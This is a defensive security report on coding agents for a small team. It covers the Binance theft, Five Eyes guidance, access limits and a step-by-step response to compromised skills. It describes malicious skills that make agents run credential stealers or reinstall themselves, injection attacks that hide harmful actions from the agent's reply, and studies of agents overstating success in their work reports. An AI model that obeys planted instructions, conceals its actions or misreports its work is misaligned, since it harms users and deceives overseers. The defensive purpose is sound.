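AI is very likely part of the reason for the rise in vulnerability reports, but its share is hard to measure. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reported in May that vulnerability reports across GitHub had quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting had more than doubled. The average person was filing more reports, as one would expect if AI tools were helping. But more people were also looking for vulnerabilities, and a larger share of projects may have started to accept private reports.

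The evidence that AI can find flaws is more direct. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. AI tools have since found many more flaws in real software, and attackers can use these tools too.

Public exploits are also appearing faster. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that the median time between a CVE's date and the first related exploit on GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the newest CVEs have had less time for late exploits to appear and raise the median. The figure also covers only CVEs with a published exploit, and most never get one.

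Pixee's *The Week the Defenders Bet on Time* (2026), a newsletter from a security vendor, reports that attackers have exploited only 1.3% of the bugs that AI discovered, the same proportion as for other bugs. If that is right, AI has increased the number of known flaws without making a typical one more likely to be exploited. At a constant rate, however, four times as many flaws would still mean four times as many exploited ones.

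AI also helps with repairs. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories with fixes or related changes that openly credited a coding agent. In each month from July to September 2026, 6.4% to 9.9% of published advisories showed some sign of an agent's involvement, compared with at most 1.1% a month until November 2025. Advisories with such signs did not get through GitHub's review any faster than others. Human checking limits the pace of that review, and faster patches don't speed it up.

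These changes give the ten-person team a reason to count its same-day deadline from the moment a reachable flaw becomes public, whether or not the flaw has a CVE. If the team can't update that quickly, it should turn off the affected feature until it can.

Routine releases can still wait. Pixee notes that Dependabot now holds back new versions for three days by default, as the team does with its agent software. The team uses the five questions to decide when to skip that wait.

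### Legal duties to report

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. After learning of the exploitation, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents.

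These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they don't create a public feed to add to a watch list. But once a manufacturer that sells a coding agent in the EU knows that attackers are using a flaw in it, the manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. It can still fix other flaws without announcing them as they are found.

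The Act is less useful for skills because people who publish free software outside any commercial activity generally don't count as manufacturers. This probably excludes many of the people who wrote the team's 12 skills.

The same deadlines apply to the team if it sells its own software in the EU and learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, even if an agent wrote the faulty code. Small companies also have to report, but the Act exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

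## Limiting the damage from unknown flaws

If attackers find a flaw before it becomes public, a team that acts on the day of disclosure is still too late. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because its maintainer has had no days to fix it. The harmful version of postmark-mcp copied users' emails for about a week before Koi reported it. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The ten-person team therefore has to limit in advance what its agent can reach, where it can send data and what it can do without a person's consent.

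### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, uses the company's incident report to trace the theft to June, when an engineer on its wallet team downloaded an altered developer tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the engineer clicked a malicious advertisement while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

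In September, they offered another engineer a job at a company that did not exist and sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

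An internal AI tool is useful to an attacker because its actions look like ordinary work and it may already have access that the attacker would otherwise have to steal, including to systems that the first compromised account can't reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a compromised agent can act as an insider threat, sending out data or disabling defences while it seems to function normally.

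In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues that the tool was the only new part of the attack. He says the other steps were conventional and did not require a model: an altered package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

The reported timeline supports Segal's view, but a single new step can still matter a great deal. This one helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others closer to the money, though they already controlled a laptop inside the company and might have found another way.

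Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, has since said that overly broad access granted for internal AI tools may have contributed to the theft, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). The report adds that investigators had not determined the final technical cause. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that she said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push. It now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require.

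### The five risks in the Five Eyes guidance

The guidance from the Australian centre and its partners is often called the Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence alliance of the five countries involved. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. One of the main points it listed is that agents should not have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

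Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, as with the purchasing agent whose permissions nobody rechecked after deployment. Design and configuration risks come from choices made during setup. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent receives broad access at startup and keeps using it without a new check for each request. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling add-on can then use account functions that should have required that check.

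Behaviour risks arise when an agent misreads a request, finds a harmful shortcut, or is manipulated by an attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one faulty part can mislead the rest. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which part caused an action, perhaps because the records are scattered or too long to be useful.

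The ten-person team has only one agent, so it has little to fear from agents misleading each other. But the structural category also covers third-party components, such as the team's skills and MCP servers. Besides recommending trusted registries and lists of approved tools, the agencies advise organisations to:

- confirm that each component is up to date before adding it;
- log the agent's use of tools in a form that people can read;
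- reduce the agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly;
- prevent the agent from changing its own privileges.

The agencies also want tool descriptions to follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often. Some of this advice conflicts in practice. Updating a skill to its newest version may mean using one that hasn't been approved yet, and the agencies don't say how long a review may take.

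### Restricting access and credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. To write release notes, the team's agent has to read code changes and tickets, save one file and post in one chat channel. If the agent can't open the customer database, a malicious skill can't use the agent to copy it, whichever unknown flaw the skill exploits. But someone has to work out what each task needs, and a developer will occasionally run into a missing permission in the middle of a job. Least privilege usually fails gradually, as people add permissions for one task and never remove them. Some services offer only broad permissions, such as a chat token that covers every channel.

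A separate account for the agent makes these limits easier to enforce. On a laptop, the operating system can stop the agent's account from opening the developer's login keys and browser data. At an outside service, an administrator can use the logs to tell the agent's actions from the developer's, and can disable one account without the other. Some services charge for the extra account. A separate account helps little if it has the same rights as the developer's, or if all ten agents share it and nobody can tell which laptop an action came from.

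Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. The chat token on the team's forgotten OpenClaw laptop was still valid months after anyone needed it. A one-hour token would have expired the same day. An hour is still enough time for an automated theft, as the first four minutes at Binance show. While it stays installed, a malicious skill may also be able to use each new token. The team also needs a system to issue the tokens, and a long task will stop partway through if a renewal fails.

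### Containing programs and connections

A sandbox can keep a skill's script away from files that the agent's account could otherwise open, but anything inside the sandbox remains exposed. Sandboxes also take time to set up, and some tools stop working in them because they rely on access to the whole computer. The boundary can have flaws, as the OpenClaw advisories showed, and a developer can weaken it by sharing an entire home folder to get one tool to run.

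Segal recommends running unvetted code in a disposable virtual machine, which he says "costs nothing and removes the entire attack". That is good advice for a coding test from a stranger, but the claim is too strong for agents. A virtual machine takes time to set up, and code inside it can misuse any real token stored there, just as it could on a laptop.

Limiting the agent's outgoing connections can reduce the damage from unknown flaws. If the agent can contact only a short list of addresses, a malicious skill can't send stolen files directly to an attacker's server or download more malware from it. The limits make research on the open web awkward, so the team might do that in a separate session without private data.

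An approved address can become harmful later. If a reviewer had approved the setup page for AIR's landing-page skill, the list would not have stopped the skill after AIR changed that page. An agent can also leak private data through permitted services. In the example team, guests can read some chat channels and customers can read replies to their tickets.

### Human approval and its limits

The agencies want people to approve actions when a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

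Approval works best against a single, visible action, such as deleting a database. It is much weaker when a one-line command runs a script, because the command doesn't show what the script does. The person also has to notice the request. Akhond and colleagues describe an OpenClaw issue in which users had trouble checking the agent's actions before it carried them out. The developers added a screen that shows pending actions and requires explicit approval.

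People may also stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Something similar happened in a 2022 break-in at Uber, when an attacker with a contractor's password kept triggering login requests until the contractor accepted one. A harmful request from an agent may be even easier to accept, because it comes during work the developer started, whereas the login requests were unexpected. The Uber case doesn't show how often developers approve harmful requests.

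Much of the difficulty comes from the number of requests. If each of the ten developers gets 40 requests on each of 22 working days, the team has to answer 8,800 a month. Even at five seconds each, which leaves almost no time to think, this takes about 12 hours. If the agent asks only before it publishes, deletes or changes permissions, each developer might get two requests a day, or 440 a month for the team. Spending a full minute on each would take a little over seven hours.

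Asking for approval less often is safe only if other controls cover the actions that no longer need it. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. This can reduce interruptions, but text that misleads the first agent may mislead the second too.

### Reversible actions and backups

A team can make many of an agent's actions easy to undo. One Reddit user in the York study advised giving the agent a GitHub token that only lets it create pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody must accept before they enter the main code. The team can also have the agent move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and copy the test database before each task that alters it.

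Backups protect against destruction and unwanted changes, but they require storage and regular practice in restoring them. They fail if the agent's account can delete them or if a copy turns out not to work in an emergency. A backup may also contain the malicious change, so the team should keep copies from several dates. The agencies recommend having a way to return an agent to a version known to work. They also recommend isolating agents where they can't write to the logs, and it makes sense to keep agents from writing to the backups too.

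Some losses are permanent because an attacker who has seen a customer's address or unreleased code can't be made to forget it. Stolen money may also be only partly recoverable. In the Binance case, authorities and companies had frozen or intercepted only about $2.85 billion by 3 November, or 45% of the stolen amount.

Stopping an agent quickly can keep a small loss from growing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that oversight may include a way to interrupt or halt an agent. But a person can't stop a theft that takes four minutes if they need ten minutes to notice it. An automatic limit, such as a cap on how many records the agent can change in an hour, works even if nobody has noticed a problem.

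### What practitioners recommend

Akhond and colleagues also collected security advice from the comments under the Reddit posts they studied. Of 1,787 comments, 315 contained usable advice, which included 543 separate suggestions. The researchers sorted these into seven strategies, which the table lists alongside the closest advice in the Five Eyes guidance.

| Strategy on Reddit | Share of suggestions | Closest advice from the agencies |
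|---|---|---|
| Access control and least privilege | 27% | Minimum access for each task; a distinct identity for each agent |
| Isolation | 17% | Sandboxes; separate areas for high-risk agents |
| Monitoring and auditing | 14% | Logs of all agent operations; alerts for unusual behaviour |
| Trust in skills and plugins | 12% | Approved tools and versions from trusted sources |
| Credentials and secrets | 10% | Credentials that expire when the job ends |
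| Human oversight | 10% | Approval before high-impact actions |
| Network security | 10% | Checks on data leaving the network |

The two sets of advice agree closely but differ in emphasis. Reddit users were mostly discussing one program on their own machines, so they warned about leaving it open to the internet, a danger the agencies give little attention. They were also blunter about marketplaces. One user told others to write their own skills and trust nothing in the store, whereas the agencies accept third-party components after checking them.

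The agencies put more emphasis than the seven Reddit strategies on what happens when prevention fails. They recommend rollback, tested response plans and clear responsibility for mistakes, while none of the Reddit strategies is specifically about backups or undoing actions. The agencies also cover large systems of many agents, for which they want cryptographic proof of each agent's identity, but a ten-person team can leave most of that guidance aside.

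Neither source measures how well the controls work. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, and the Reddit percentages show only how often commenters suggested each control. Least privilege may rank first partly because many of the original posts complained about access. Commenters and government experts also draw on the same decades of computer security practice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

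### The case against so much caution

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Resilience here means that part of a system can fail without the whole collapsing, and reversibility means that people can undo what the system did.

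Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what makes the team's agent useful. A coding agent has to read unreleased code, which is sensitive. It saves the most time when it can follow a bug through unfamiliar files, try several repairs and run the tests while the developer does something else. An agent that waits for permission at every step may be slower than a developer working alone. Delay can also harm security, because flaws in the team's own product may go unrepaired for longer.

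The British agency is more encouraging in a text that New Business republished, expecting agents to bring significant benefits in many settings, particularly for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. Arguably, an ordinary script can already do many of those tasks. The joint guidance also suggests that organisations consider simplifying or dropping repetitive work before giving it to an agent.

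This objection is strong against a blanket ban on sensitive work, and the agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a failure can harm many people. It is much weaker against containment. An agent working in a sandbox with a copy of the project can try ten repairs without asking, because the worst result is a ruined copy. A separate account with narrow permissions also makes it safer to leave the agent working alone. The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, which lets the team regain some of the lost efficiency after seeing how the agent behaves.

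### The same malicious skill in two setups

Suppose a harmful revision of the release-notes skill gets past the team's reviewer. A developer uses it on Monday, and nobody notices anything wrong until Thursday.

In the first setup, the agent runs under the developer's account and can execute commands without asking. In the second, it has its own account and works in a sandbox containing a copy of one project. The MCP servers run outside the sandbox and use tokens that expire after an hour. The agent can use these servers to read that project's code changes and tickets, and to post in one chat channel after the developer approves the text. The only other address it can contact is the model supplier's.

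| | Developer's full access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The attacker can copy and change every project the developer can | Excerpts from one project could appear in the post; the original code is safe |
| Tickets and chat | The attacker can read everything the developer can and post in the developer's name | Private text from one project's tickets could appear in the post |
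| Credentials | The four service tokens, login keys, browser sessions and any saved database passwords | None copied |
| Test database | The attacker can change or delete the data | Not connected for this task |
| Files on the laptop | The attacker can read or delete any file the developer can | Only the project copy is at risk |
| Time | The attacker has access from Monday until someone cancels every stolen credential | The skill can do harm only while it runs, but it gets another chance at each use |

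With full access, the team could lose its code, its customers' data and control of its accounts before Thursday. With restricted access, the most likely loss is a confidential detail in a chat message that guests can read, and that would happen only if the developer approved the message without reading it properly. The release notes could also be wrong. In both cases the team has to remove the skill and check what it did, but with restricted access it would have far fewer systems to check.

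The restricted setup could fail too. If the skill escaped from the sandbox through an unknown flaw, it would still run under the agent's account, which can't open the developer's keys. Such layers help most when they fail for different reasons. They offer less protection if a hurried developer turns off the sandbox and also approves the skill's request without reading it.

Restrictions may not save working time. If they take five minutes of each developer's day, the ten-person team loses about 183 hours over 220 working days. Cleaning up after an incident in the first setup might take all ten people two full days, or 160 hours, so even with one such incident every year, the restrictions would take more time than they save. The stronger reason for them is that no amount of work can undo the theft of code and customer data.

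The team can reduce the daily inconvenience by reserving the tightest limits for sessions that read outside text or use third-party skills. If it has only an afternoon, it could still create a separate account for the agent on each laptop and move the agent's work there. Developers would hardly notice the change on most days, and a malicious skill would no longer have direct access to the developers' login keys and browser sessions.

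## Responding when a skill or agent is compromised

Restricted access limits what a malicious skill can take, but someone still has to notice the attack, stop it and repair the damage. In the release-notes example, nobody noticed the harmful skill for three days. The team could reconstruct what happened during that time only from records it was already keeping.

### What to record beforehand

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends keeping records of at least a model's prompts, outputs, tool calls and searches of stored documents. A team whose agent runs on laptops also needs operating system records, because a list of tool calls shows that a script ran but not what it did.

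| Record | What it can show after an incident |
|---|---|
| Tool calls, with times | Which commands the agent ran, and what it had read just before |
| Files opened and changed | Whether a program read login keys or saved passwords |
| Outgoing connections | Whether a laptop contacted an attacker's server, and when |
| Skill versions and file hashes | Which laptops had the harmful version, and from what date |
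| Agent version, model and settings | Whether an update or a changed permission played a part |

The agent's logs should go to a separate machine where the agent can't alter them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical update agent that deletes firewall logs because a user slipped an instruction to do so into an ordinary request about patches. Logs can also contain customers' data and stray passwords, so only a few people should be able to read them.

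### Signs of a compromise

The clearest signs of a compromise are actions unrelated to any current task. The agent might read saved passwords while writing release notes, or a laptop might contact an address that no approved skill uses. Other signs are a skill whose hash has changed and a new MCP server that nobody added. The team should also check the outside services for unfamiliar logins and new access keys. Wise's *AI Incident Response*, a guide from the security company Zenity, adds sudden permission errors and repeated attempts to reach the same resource.

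Most of these signs can have innocent causes, such as an update that contacts a new server. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises declaring an incident when events meet criteria defined in advance. The ten-person team might decide that an unexplained read of a password file followed by an unknown connection always counts as an incident, while either one alone needs to be explained the same day.

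### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

When a developer suspects a problem, the agent's own report of what it did may be unreliable, because the model writes it from the same prompt that may contain the attacker's instructions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a September 2026 paper on agents' records, distinguishes this report from the log of tool calls the agent executed.

Such reports are often wrong even without an attacker. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated success, for example by saying a fix worked when the records didn't show that it had. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the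 user reports it studied involved agents misdescribing their own actions. That is a share of user reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents do this.

An attacker can also make the agent hide what happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which attacks generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Newer models probably resist these attacks better, but a reassuring reply is still poor evidence that nothing happened.

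The agent's account can suggest where to look, and software can help compare it with the log. Yang and colleagues built a checker that scored 93.06% on a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, but they did not test it on agents under attack. The checker needs the agent's work records as well as its report.

### The look-alike Paperclip skills

A campaign in July 2026 shows how long a harmful skill can go unnoticed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the project behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copy's skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, unchanged from the real ones. On 11 July, the attacker added a set-up document that led agents to download and run a program that steals credentials.

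Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the skills had been harmful for about 22 days. The same attacker had put two malicious packages on PyPI, where others discovered the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. This is only one attacker, but the contrast suggests PyPI's users had better early warning.

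The six skills' counters showed more than 1.7 million installations in total. This counts installations, not people, so anyone who installed all six skills was counted six times. If everyone did, the total would represent about 283,000 people, or fewer if some installed the same skill more than once. Some installations also came before the skills became harmful.

Not every installation led to a theft. The skills directed agents to the set-up document only when Paperclip had to be installed or started, so many agents may never have opened it. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also says the number of victims is unknown, despite its headline.

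Zenity sells agent security and announced a free skill-testing service with these findings, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Outside sources support some of its account. Other researchers reported the two PyPI packages, and archived copies of skills.sh show the skills among the site's most popular that month. The articles in TechRadar and The Next Web add less support because they rely on Zenity's research.

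### Why removing the skill is not enough

Removing a skill from a marketplace does not remove the copies on users' machines and in other repositories. Aikido, a security company, traced one faulty skill text to 237 GitHub repositories, most of them direct copies of a single project. The text included an instruction to run a package that did not exist until an Aikido researcher claimed its name. Attackers can also republish a removed skill. After ClawHub removed a malicious skill on 3 February, Snyk found a renamed version with nearly 100 installations.

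After a user uninstalls a compromised skill, any passwords and tokens it stole still work, and a program it started may still be running. The skill may also have changed the agent's settings. Zenity (2026) found one skill that contained instructions for the agent to alter its standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill after deletion. Another replaced Claude's built-in skill-creation tool without the user being notified.

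Replacing compromised agent software may not remove an attacker's access. *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a compromised extension that added a login key to the computer and installed a way to remain active before a new version replaced it. Updating the extension would not necessarily remove that key, so the attacker could still log in.

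### The response in order

One person should lead the response so that two colleagues don't each assume the other has cancelled a token. Teams without an AI specialist can use OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), which assumes no deep knowledge of generative AI.

1. **Stop the agent.** End its sessions, cancel its scheduled tasks and disconnect the laptop from the network. Stopping one session is enough only if the problem is confined to it. Wise recommends going further when agents share credentials, or when saved memory or waiting tasks could restart the harm.

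2. **Preserve the records.** Copy the logs, session transcripts, settings and the skill's folder before deleting anything. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives a temporary folder as the default place for its logs, and many computers clear such folders when they restart. Copying may take half an hour, so a second person should start on the credentials at once.

3. **Revoke and replace credentials.** Use a clean computer, because malware on the affected one could steal the replacements. Cover everything the agent's account could read, including logged-in browser sessions. The Paperclip malware checked 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer for files such as login keys and cloud passwords. The team should also look for keys that the attacker created, since changing the old ones won't cancel those.

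4. **Find every copy of the skill.** Search the laptops, the internal catalogue, project repositories and backups. A hash finds exact copies, while a search for a distinctive sentence can find edited ones.

5. **Inspect memory and settings.** Look for leftover instructions in the agent's saved notes and standing instructions. Compare its hooks, MCP servers and permissions with the inventory, and check for unfamiliar programs that start with the computer.

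6. **Rebuild from a known version.** If a malicious program ran, erase the laptop and reinstall its software, because the program may have changed files that nobody thought to check. Restore the team's own files from a backup made before the attack. Wise suggests returning the agent's abilities in stages, starting with read-only access.

7. **Notify the people affected.** Colleagues need to know which credentials no longer work, and customers may need to know what the attacker saw. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the authority. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

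8. **Report to the marketplace and the maintainer.** Give the skill's exact version, its source, the time of the incident and what the agent did, after removing passwords from the transcript. If the skill imitates another project, tell the real maintainer too. A first report can go out as soon as the records are safe, since other people may still be installing the skill.

NIST notes that watching an attacker or investigating thoroughly can conflict with returning to normal work quickly. A ten-person team has little to gain from watching an attacker use its tokens, so it should revoke them before it fully understands the attack.

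### The team's first day

Suppose one of the team's 12 skills came from the look-alike Paperclip repository. The reviewer approved a clean copy on 8 July but didn't notice that the publisher was false. On 27 July, the skills lead imported the version from 11 July, which had passed the 14-day wait. The lead read the changes to the main file but not the new set-up document.

The team reads about the campaign at nine on Thursday, 6 August. The inventory lists one skill from the repository, and the skill's files match the hashes that Zenity Labs published for the harmful files. Three of the ten laptops have that version. By half past nine, their owners have stopped the agents and disconnected the laptops, and the updates lead has cancelled the four service tokens on each, 12 in all.

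The logs are on a separate machine, so the team can trust them more than anything on the laptops. On two laptops, the agent never opened the set-up document, and neither laptop contacted the attacker's server. On the third, the agent opened the document on 30 July and ran the program it pointed to. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and otherwise treating the installation as an exposure to investigate.

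Because the third laptop's agent was still running under its developer's account, the team replaces that developer's login keys and database password and ends every browser session. The code host's records show that someone downloaded one private project from an unfamiliar address on 31 July, but they show no changes to its code. The ticket service's records show that someone also read 40 customer tickets.

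In the afternoon, one person erases and rebuilds the third laptop while another checks the agents' notes and settings on the other two. A text search finds one more copy of the skill in a project template that a developer had taken from a public repository. The team deletes its copy and reports the repository to GitHub. The tickets contain names and email addresses, so the team's lawyer starts writing the notice to the authority. If the team became aware of the breach at ten that morning, the 72 hours end at ten on Sunday morning.

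### The same day without an inventory

If the team has no inventory or logs, it responds to the same notice by asking in the chat whether anyone has used a Paperclip skill. Two developers say yes, one isn't sure, and another is on holiday. The marketplace page is gone, so nobody can look up what the skill contained. A quick search misses the copy on one laptop because its folder has a different name.

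Even after finding the skill, the team can't tell which laptops ran the malicious program, so it has to treat all ten as compromised and replace 40 service tokens instead of 12. If rebuilding a laptop takes four hours, the team spends 40 hours rebuilding instead of four. The services' own records may still show the downloaded project and the 40 tickets, but the team has no list of which token belonged to which laptop.

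If the team instead just deleted every copy of the skill it found and returned to work, the attacker would still have the third developer's tokens and login keys. This would take much less work that afternoon, but the team might mistake a theft in September for a new incident.

Deleting logs too early causes similar trouble. The notice came 26 days after the skills turned harmful, so a team that kept logs for two weeks would have had none from before 23 July. Its logs would still cover the day the program ran in this example, but a team that had installed the skill earlier might have lost the evidence. Zenity also reports a malicious skill that went undetected for several months, so keeping logs for at least six months seems reasonable if the team can protect them.

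### What the incident should change

NIST recommends looking for the underlying causes of an incident. Here they include the team's process, which let one person approve a revision after reading only part of it, as well as any carelessness by the reviewer. The team should now require a second person to review any new file, download or web address. The first reviewer should reach a project's repository through its official website, a step that would have exposed the look-alike account.

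The 14-day wait also failed, since the harmful version became eligible on 25 July, eight days before its removal. A 30-day wait would have blocked that version, but not the skill that went undetected for months. The team can keep the 14-day wait, but it should always run the sandbox test when a revision adds a command or web address. In that test, the developer should request a task that makes the agent open the set-up document, because an ordinary planning task might not.

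The largest change should be to the agent's access. If the agent had used a separate account and one-hour tokens, the attacker would have had much less to use from the third laptop. The agent didn't need the code host or customers' tickets to plan work in Paperclip, so the team should remove access to both from sessions that use the replacement skill.
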